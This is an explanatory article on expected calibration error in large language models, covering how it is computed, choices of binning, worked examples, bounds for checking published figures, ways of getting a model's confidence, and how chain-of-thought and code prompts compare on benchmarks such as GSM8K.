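# Expected calibration error in large language models, and how prompt format changes it

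## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. If it rains on only half of the 70% days, the forecasts are not calibrated, even if each one seemed reasonable when it was made.

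A language model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The simplest of several ways to get this number is to ask the model for a percentage. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, at every level of confidence. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

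The standard formal statement comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to this:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A language model's confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, the fraction that is correct equals p. Out of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, we should expect 80 to be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It has to hold at every level of confidence, so it isn't enough for average confidence to match overall accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and half with 0.6, and gets 75% right in each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.75, but it is overconfident at 0.9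 and underconfident at 0.6.

Researchers can't check calibration exactly, because confidence is continuous and a test has a limited number of questions, which means few answers share the same confidence. They instead group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

Calibrated confidence is useful because people and programs can act on it. A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, ask for human help, or pass its confidence to another system that uses the answer. These three uses come from *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023), the main study of code prompts and calibration. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a diagnostic network that refers uncertain cases to a doctor and a self-driving car that relies on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure. All of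 these uses depend on a threshold. If answers with confidence 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, a rule that accepts them without review will let through four times as many errors as its designer intended.

### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the reliability diagram

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measure overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. They asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write out probabilities for their answers on several sets of questions. The models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

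That average hides a strong effect of difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In another task, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess would be within a given number of years. With a margin of one year, the hardest version, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. We should expect some pattern like this if confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, because accuracy then falls more steeply than confidence as questions get harder. Whether a model is found to be overconfident therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

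A reliability diagram shows calibration across the range of confidence, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point or bar for each bin. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence of about 0.9 and gets 35 right. The point for that bin is at 0.9 across and 0.7 up, which is 0.2 below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident by 0.2 in that bin. If the same model gives 20 answers with confidence of about 0.4 and gets 12 right, the point for that bin is 0.2 above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident there.

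Guo and colleagues used reliability diagrams to compare a small, older image classifier with a much deeper and more accurate one. The older network's confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network's confidence was much higher than its accuracy, so the more accurate network was worse calibrated. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

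Reliability diagrams can mislead because the points do not show how many answers each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal may represent a thousand answers or five, and with five, one more correct answer moves the point by 0.2. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns about this noise and prints a histogram of confidence next to each diagram, which is good practice.

### One problem under three prompts

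A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of prompt. Each began with a few solved examples, but the solutions took a different form in each kind. One example problem is roughly this: Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left?

Under a direct-answer prompt, the examples pair each question with a bare answer, and the model replies in kind:

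> 8

Under a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, the examples include written reasoning, and the model reasons in prose before it answers:

> Five bagels at $3 each cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. Olivia had 23 dollars, so 23 − 15 = 8 dollars are left. The answer is 8.

Under a code prompt, the examples are short programs, and the model writes another one:

```
money_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
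spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = money_at_start - spent
```

The number 8 does not appear in the program. In Gao and colleagues' method, program-aided language models (PAL), the model reads the problem, decides which quantities matter and writes a program with the operations that connect them. A Python interpreter then runs the program to produce the answer. The solved examples in a PAL prompt leave out the final answers because the model never has to state one.

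Most of the gain in accuracy depends on that second step, running the program in Python. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, PAL solved 72.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When Gao and colleagues had the model write the program and then work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2%, compared with 19.7% for the direct-answer prompt and 65.6% for CoT.

The method also needs a model that can program. With text-davinci-001, an earlier OpenAI model, PAL solved 8.6% of the same problems and CoT solved 26.5%.

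The interpreter removes only errors of calculation. In another of the paper's examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The CoT answer computed 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The subtraction is right, but the returned loaves should have been added, giving 74. A program with the same sign error would also print 62 every time it ran. Exact execution is therefore no evidence that an answer is correct, which matters when someone tries to estimate confidence from the results.

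### The benchmarks

Kabra and colleagues compared CoT and code prompts on five benchmarks that Gao and colleagues had already used to measure accuracy. The table gives the number of questions in the calibration study and the accuracy Gao and colleagues report for Codex under each prompt. Gao and colleagues used larger versions of Date Understanding and Object Counting, with 369 and 1,000 questions.

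| Benchmark | Questions | Task | Direct | CoT | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | School word problems | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K Hard | 1,319 | The same problems with large numbers | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Date Understanding | 360 | Work out a date from a description | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Object Counting | 250 | Count the items of some kind in a list | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
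| Repeat Copy | 32 | Write out words as instructed | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

GSM8K problems take a few steps of elementary arithmetic, mostly with small numbers. To make GSM8K Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. For example, a robe that took 2 bolts of blue fiber now takes 2,287,720. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply, mainly because of arithmetic errors. The team compared 25 answers by hand, and in 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical to that on the easy version.

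To avoid recalculating over a thousand GSM8K Hard answers by hand, the team took PAL programs that had solved the original questions and ran them again with the new numbers. Only 50 questions needed manual answers. The team checked 25 of the programs and found no mistakes, but any errors the programs did introduce into the answer key would tend to favor code in a comparison with prose. Some of the new questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars in total, 9,318,738 of them red, and asks how many are yellow.

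The other three tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many research teams wrote together. In Object Counting, the model might have to count the objects in a list of three couches, a lamp, a stove, a table, a fridge and a microwave (eight). In Date Understanding, it might have to work out today's date from yesterday's. In Repeat Copy, it might have to write "python" twice and "data" once, and repeat that sequence three times.

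Object Counting and Date Understanding also belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. Repeat Copy cannot be one of them, although Gao and colleagues and Kabra and colleagues both say it is. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the selection left out every task with fewer than 103 examples, and Repeat Copy has 32. Each question is therefore worth about 3 percentage points, and the surprising lead of direct answers over CoT on this task is a difference of four questions.

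### Which of these tests still separate models?

GSM8K no longer separates strong models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put frontier accuracy at about 95% and estimated that about 5% of the questions are faulty. After they removed or corrected the bad questions in a sample, 274 remained, and the 24 models they tested made between 1 and 19 errors on them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports 93.6% accuracy for the smallest model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5/4 generation, which is no longer current, and 97.0% for both the middle and the largest.

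Scores this high make GSM8K a weak test of calibration too. A model that gets 97% right and reports complete certainty every time has a calibration error of only 0.03, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Faulty questions also distort the measurement, because a model that is rightly sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on new problems of matching difficulty and found drops in accuracy of up to 8%, with signs that some models had partly memorized GSM8K. Frontier models showed little of this.

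Object Counting and Date Understanding have also become easy for the best models. Several models tested by Vendrow and colleagues made no errors on Object Counting, and Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, found that the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. They wrote a harder replacement for each task. On the new Object Counting, which has very long lists and many distractors, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 90.0%. On Time Arithmetic, which replaces Date Understanding, scores ranged from 4.0% to 77.0%. These versions clearly separated the models of early 2025, though a score of 90% leaves little room for later models to improve. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) instead made the old Object Counting task harder by lengthening its lists to between 10 and 50 objects.

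Repeat Copy has too few questions to rank models that are close together. GSM8K Hard may still separate models that do the arithmetic in prose, but for models that use an interpreter, the size of the numbers hardly matters, so the test is little more than GSM8K with some nonsensical questions mixed in.

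## How is expected calibration error calculated?

Expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all of a model's answers. The exact definition is:

ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ]

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between a model's confidence in an answer and the probability that an answer given with that confidence is correct. Because the difference is absolute, overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error. The average is over all the model's answers, so a confidence level the model uses often has more weight than one it rarely uses. ECE is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and can't be higher than 1. Researchers report it as a fraction or a percentage, so 0.046 and 4.6% are the same result.

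The earlier model was right 75% of the time at both 0.9 and 0.6 confidence. Its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15 at each level, so its ECE is 0.15, even though its average confidence matches its accuracy.

On a real test, too few answers share the same confidence to use this definition directly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about language models' forecasts of real events.

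Putting each answer in its own bin would make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers with slightly different confidences, all very close to 0.7, and gets 70 of them right. A correct answer counts as 1, so its gap from the model's confidence is about 0.3. A wrong answer counts as 0, so its gap is about 0.7. The average gap is about 0.42, even though the model's true calibration error is 0. If all 100 answers go in one bin, their average confidence and their accuracy are both about 0.7, so the gap is about 0.

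The usual formula therefore compares averages within bins:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over m = 1, …, M

- n is the total number of answers.
- M is the number of bins, and m is the number of a particular bin.
- Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, and |Bₘ| is how many there are.
- acc(Bₘ) is the accuracy in the bin.
- conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence of the answers in the bin.

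Each bin's gap is weighted by the bin's share of the answers, and an empty bin adds nothing. With many answers and narrow bins, the accuracy in each bin is close to the true probability of being correct at that level of confidence, so the sum is close to the exact value. With fewer answers or wider bins, the sum can be too high or too low. For this reason, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", but most researchers use the same name for both the exact quantity and the estimate.

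Binning introduces less error when confidence can take only a few values. Kabra and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence, so confidence was always a multiple of 0.1. Ten bins of width 0.1 give each possible value its own bin, so the only remaining source of error is the limited number of questions.

### Where the formula comes from

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) to compare methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities. Their classifiers answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a disease. They divided the predictions into ten bins and compared each bin's average predicted probability of "yes" with the fraction of its cases where "yes" was true. For ECE, researchers usually cite the same team's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*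 (2015). It gives the same formula with K bins instead of ten, though its experiments still used ten.

In both papers, the team wrote only that they sorted the predictions and divided them into bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this left unclear how to choose the bin edges and how to handle problems with more than two possible answers.

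In 2017, Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, with 15 bins in their main results. They defined confidence as the probability the network assigned to the class it chose, and accuracy as the fraction of those choices that were right. Kabra and colleagues use the same formula for language models, with the model's answer in place of the chosen class.

The two versions treat low probabilities differently. Suppose a model gives a team a 10% chance of winning. In the 2014 version, this forecast goes in a low bin, and we check how often such teams win. In the 2017 version, the forecast counts as an answer that the team will not win, with 90% confidence, and we check how often such answers are right. Yang and colleagues kept the 2014 version, which suits their forecasts because the model states a probability and doesn't have to choose an answer.

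### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size. With ten bins, the first covers confidence up to 0.1, the second covers 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. Guo and colleagues put a value that falls on an edge into the lower bin, so a confidence of exactly 0.8 goes in the 0.7 to 0.8 bin. Their intervals leave out a confidence of exactly 0, so a program has to add it to the first bin.

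Researchers usually use 10 or 15 bins. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists 10, 15 or 20 as usual. Lane adds that researchers normally pick the number arbitrarily, although one attempt to find the best number for a test of 5,000 examples got 14, so the usual choices may be reasonable.

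With equal-width bins, most answers fall into the highest bins because networks tend to be very confident. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE. Equal-count bins avoid this by sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into groups of the same size, so that every bin has the same weight.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them with confidence above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins would put all 900 in the top bin, while ten equal-count bins would divide them among nine bins of 100, which shows whether answers at 0.99 are more accurate than answers at 0.92. But the other 100 answers would then share a single bin that may stretch from 0 to 0.9, which hides any differences in calibration within it.

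Equal-count bins also need a rule for ties, which are common when a language model states its confidence in round numbers. If 600 answers all have confidence 0.95, sorting by confidence doesn't determine which of them go in the same bin, so the calculated error may depend on the order of the questions in the file.

Equal-width bins are still more common, though Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins give less biased estimates. Some recent studies, including *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), let an algorithm choose the number of bins.

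### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions using only four levels of confidence. Each level falls in its own bin with either 10 or 15 equal-width bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 (underconfident) | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.03 |
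| 1.0 | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which here is also 0.10.

We can get the same result by counting answers, using a form of the formula given in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026). If the model were calibrated, we would expect 3 correct answers in the first bin (10 × 0.3), then 10, 24 and 40 in the others. It actually got 2, 12, 21 and 36 right, which is 1 fewer, 2 more, 3 fewer and 4 fewer than expected. Adding these differences regardless of direction gives 10 answers out of 100, or an expected calibration error of 0.10.

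If we keep the sign of each bin's gap, the total is 1 − 2 + 3 + 4 = 6, the difference between the 77 correct answers that the model's confidence implies and the 71 it gave. Average confidence is 0.77 and accuracy is 0.71, so the signed gap is only 0.06, because the underconfident bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other three.

The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. With only two equal-width bins, the answers at 0.3 and 0.5 share a bin, and their differences of 1 and −2 add up to −1. The differences for the answers at 0.8 and 1.0 add up to 7. ECE drops to 0.08, though the model has not changed. With a single bin, it drops to 0.06, which equals the signed gap.

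### Two bounds for checking published figures

The example suggests a general rule:

ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

ECE is always at least as large as the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. Each bin has an expected number of correct answers, which is the sum of its confidences, and an actual number. Subtracting the actual number from the expected number in each bin, adding up the differences, and dividing by the total number of answers gives average confidence minus accuracy. Adding up the absolute values of the differences instead, and dividing by the same total, gives ECE. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the first sum but not in the second. This holds for any number of bins, however their edges are chosen.

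The rule gives a minimum for ECE even when a paper reports only averages. In the study by Michael and colleagues described earlier, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so ECE over all those answers together must be at least 0.09, whatever bins are used.

If every bin is overconfident, nothing cancels and the two sums are equal. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so there is also an upper limit:

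ECE = average confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model with 90% accuracy that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above 0.10, however badly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE reaches 0.10 only if it is completely certain of every answer.

This upper limit helps when comparing results at different levels of accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.44% for a network that reads house numbers, where the error rate was 1.98%. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the ECE was 5.48% and the error rate was 22.31%. The first ECE is far lower, but each is between a fifth and a quarter of the network's error rate. Guo and colleagues use this comparison to explain why their lowest ECEs are so low.

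The bounds assume that the accuracy and the ECE come from the same answers, that each bin's confidence is the average confidence of its answers rather than the bin's midpoint, and that ECE averages the gaps without squaring them. Some researchers, including Roelofs and colleagues in their experiments, instead take the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. The lower bound still holds for that version, but the upper bound doesn't. Published figures are rounded, so a violation of 0.005 or less can be ignored.

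Kabra and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports both accuracy and ECE, so we can compare its Object Counting results with the upper limit. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, chain-of-thought prompts gave 59.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.29, well under the limit of 0.41. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.88. Code prompts gave 98.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02, which is excellent calibration but also the highest ECE that an overconfident model with this accuracy could have. The ten programs for each question almost always produced the same answer, so the model's confidence was close to 1 throughout.

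If the ECE is greater than 1 minus the accuracy, at least one bin is underconfident. With code prompts, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had an accuracy of 92.4%, which gives a limit of 0.076, and its ECE was 0.14. Underconfidence is plausible here because the most common of ten sampled answers can be right even when only six or seven samples agree on it.

For gpt-3.5-turbo, another OpenAI model, the preprint lists 82.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.38 with chain-of-thought prompts, which is harder to explain. Overconfident bins can contribute at most 0.176 to ECE, because their excess confidence can't be greater than the share of answers that are wrong. Underconfident bins would have to contribute at least 0.204, which would make the model underconfident overall, with an average confidence of about 0.80 or less. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of 0.38 only if accuracy were 62%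 or lower, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.

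## Where does a language model's confidence number come from?

A classifier produces a confidence number along with its answer. For example, if an image classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "horse" 0.1, it answers "cat" with confidence 0.7.

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These are probabilities of pieces of text, and many different texts can express the same answer. Researchers who want one confidence number per answer have to choose how to get it. Most use one of four sources:

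| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | How likely the model was to write this exact answer |
| Probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One short call | How likely the model is to reply that the answer is correct |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | The number the model writes when asked |
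| Sample agreement | Text only | Many full answers | How often the model reaches the same answer |

How researchers get a confidence number often depends on their access to the model. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide token probabilities. Michael and colleagues got no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek's models. For GPT-4o they got only the five most likely tokens at each step, so they assigned probability 0 to any answer option missing from those five.

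### Answer-token probability

Using token probabilities as confidence works best on multiple-choice questions, where one token, such as "B", is the whole answer. The model then behaves like a classifier with a label for each option. Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't options, so researchers divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. If "B" has probability 0.6 and the other options total 0.3, the confidence in B is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

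When an answer has several tokens, there are two common ways to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but this falls as the text gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is 0.66 for a four-token answer and 0.12 for a twenty-token answer. The other way is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and exponentiate the result, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

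Summing the logarithms of the token probabilities (equivalent to multiplying the probabilities) can give a very different ECE from averaging them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares both methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, ECE was 0.576 with the sum and 0.383 with the average. For Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, ECE was almost the same with either method, at 0.131 and 0.134.

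Neither method works well with the prompts in this comparison. Under a chain-of-thought prompt, the model often states its answer in the reasoning before writing the final answer, and Michael and colleagues warn that this biases the probability of the answer token. Under a code prompt, the model writes a program instead of the answer, and the program's token probabilities partly reflect choices that don't affect the result, such as variable names.

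### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Another approach is to show the model the question and its own answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "True" as the next token, usually divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Researchers call this P(True).

P(True) works for answers of any length, because the reply is always a single word. But that word can correspond to several tokens, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds their probabilities. On the ARC-Challenge questions, this gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B an ECE of 0.320, which is still poor but better than either way of combining answer tokens.

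If token probabilities are hidden, the model's written reply can serve as a cruder substitute. BSDetector, which Wang and Zhang review, scores "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. It then combines this score with a measure of consistency between samples.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest confidence number to get from a model that returns only text. The prompt asks for an answer and a number, and the model might reply "Answer: 42. Confidence: 80". The number then only has to be divided by 100.

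The model produces this number the same way it produces any other text, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty. The numbers also tend to be round. When Michael and colleagues asked models for the probability that a guess about someone's age at death was close enough, 91.4% of the replies from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models.

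The confidence numbers that models state are also mostly high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

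Some models don't reliably give a number. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for its confidence on 50 competition mathematics problems and could read a number for only three. If the unreadable replies are left out, the ECE covers only the remaining questions.

### Sample agreement

Sample agreement uses the model's behavior over repeated attempts. Kabra and colleagues used it for both prose and code, and it suits that comparison because it needs only final answers. The procedure has four steps:

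1. Draw K samples by giving the model the same prompt K times, with the sampling temperature above 0 so that the responses can differ.
2. Get an answer from each sample. For prose, a script finds the final answer, such as the number after "The answer is". For code, an interpreter runs the program and its output is the answer.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
4. Take the most common answer as the model's answer, and its share of the K samples as the confidence.

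Suppose a model writes ten programs for the earlier bagel problem. Seven print 8, two add the cost and print 38, and one subtracts the price of a single bagel and prints 20. The model's answer is 8, with confidence 0.7. The seven programs can use different variables and steps, since only their outputs have to match.

A confidence number computed from repeated samples depends on whether samples with no readable answer are counted. If two of ten programs crash, six print 8 and two print 7, the confidence in 8 is 0.6 if the crashes are counted and 0.75 if they aren't. This choice can affect a comparison between prose and code, because prose can't crash, though it can end without a readable answer.

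Sampling takes a lot of compute. Ten samples for each question in GSM8K means generating 13,190 full responses, and 50 samples means 65,950. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) drew 40 per question in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, but found notable improvements in calibration with as few as three to five.

The largest share does not depend on how the remaining samples divide. If five of ten samples give one answer, the confidence is 0.5 whether the other five all agree on a second answer or all differ. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested the gap between the largest and second-largest shares, which is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. They recommend this gap as a robust default, although the largest share alone did better for most of the open models they tested.

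A more basic limitation is that agreement measures how often the model repeats an answer, and a model can repeat a wrong one. Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On the questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest model, gpt-4.1, had an average agreement of 0.89 but was right only 48% of the time. Its ECE was 0.41, equal to the difference between its average agreement and its accuracy, so the model was overconfident at essentially every level of agreement.

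A smaller test of three Claude models gave a similar result. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had an average agreement of 0.94 and answered 58% of 48 GPQA questions correctly, which gave an ECE of 0.35.

Some of this agreement has little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, gpt-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of questions. Measuring agreement among samples that all use one order can't detect this effect. GSM8K's open-ended arithmetic questions have no options to shuffle, so they avoid this problem.

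### When are two answers the same?

Merging answers that mean the same thing is easy when the answer is a number and harder when it is a phrase. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times. Four of the answers are "Paris", two are "It's Paris", one is "The capital of France is Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "Marseille". The most common answer has a share of 0.4 if only identical text is grouped, and 0.7 if the three versions of Paris are merged.

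Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make this step explicit with a function B that assigns every response to a class of equivalent answers. The model's probability for a class is the total probability of all the texts in it:

P(class k) = Σ P(text), summed over every text that B puts in class k

The confidence is the probability of the most likely class. Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the confidence by drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and taking the share in the largest class.

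Their function first reduces each response to a short answer. For mathematics problems with brief or step-by-step responses, simple text matching finds the final answer. For full-sentence responses, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, extracts the answer, so "It's Paris" becomes "Paris". The function then removes differences in capitalization, spacing and mathematical notation.

For answers outside mathematics, Qwen3-14B then checks whether two short answers to the question are equivalent, because "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" still differ as text. The function groups equivalent answers, and the model's answer counts as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer.

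Confidence therefore depends on B as well as on the model. If B treats equivalent answers as different, it splits one class into several and makes confidence too low, while merging different answers makes confidence too high. A model can be calibrated under one choice of B and miscalibrated under another.

Theory also supports combining the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECUASn* that a measure of uncertainty should reflect how much different errors matter to the user. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally useful to someone who wants to know the capital of France, so the relevant probability is the total for all answers that mean Paris.

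### How many samples are enough?

The top answer's share of a small sample tends to be higher than its true probability, because the procedure picks whichever answer came up most often. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, so the true probability of each is 0.5. Ten samples split evenly only about 25% of the time. Any other split gives one answer a share of at least 0.6. Including even splits, the top answer's share averages about 0.62.

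For an even number of samples K, the expected share of the more common answer is:

1/2 + C(K, K/2) / 2^(K+1)

Here C(K, K/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the K samples. The formula gives 0.623 for K = 10 and 0.556 for K = 50, so taking five times as many samples only cuts the excess over 0.5 by about half, from about 0.12 to 0.06.

This excess can look like overconfidence. If one of the two answers is right on every question, the majority answer will be right half the time, but its average confidence with ten samples will be 0.62. The measured gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.12, even though the model's underlying probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

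The problem mostly affects questions on which the model's answers are closely split. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the majority answer's expected share of ten samples is 0.71, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.90. The share in any one set of ten samples is still noisy. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples 35% of the time, so ten identical answers don't mean that the model would never answer differently.

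Small samples also limit the possible confidence values. With K = 10, confidence can take at most ten values, and on a question with four options it can't be below 0.3, because at least three of the ten samples must have the same answer.

Ten equal-width bins separate these values only if each bin includes its upper edge. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, 0.9 and 1.0 usually fall together in the last bin, where overconfidence at one can cancel underconfidence at the other. With K = 50, each bin covers five possible values, so some cancellation is possible under either rule.

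### How much does the source change ECE?

Ding compared three sources of confidence using gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. ECE was 0.30 for sample agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). The figures for sample agreement and P(True) cover the same 50 answers, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the gap between them. The figure for stated confidence covers only the 39 questions with a readable number. With so few questions, chance could account for much of the difference between the sources.

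Averaging the ranks of the three gave an ECE of only 0.13, but this may be due more to the scale than to better information. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 for any model, which is close to gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy of about half on GPQA.

A larger comparison shows wider gaps. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on about 500 to 1,000 questions per method from each of these sets:

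| Questions | Answer-token probability | Stated confidence | Similarity between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.203 | 0.183 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.147 | 0.309 | 0.134 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.104 | 0.335 | not reported |

On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% while its accuracy was 65.1%, and the ECE of stated confidence was more than three times that of answer-token probability. On BoolQ, stated confidence did slightly better than answer-token probability, so which source is better depends on the task.

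These methods differ somewhat from the standard ones. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the answer-token probabilities to run from 0 to 1 across each test, so an answer's confidence depends partly on the other questions. They measured consistency as the average similarity between pairs of samples, rather than the share of samples that give the most common answer. Accuracy also varied with the method, from 50% to 61% on TriviaQA, so the columns don't describe exactly the same answers.

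One of their other results is below the lower bound on ECE given earlier. For similarity between samples on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, they report an average confidence of 61.5%, an accuracy of 83.2% and an ECE of 0.149. If all three figures describe the same answers, the ECE must be at least 0.217. The TriviaQA figures satisfy the bound, but the consistency results deserve some caution.

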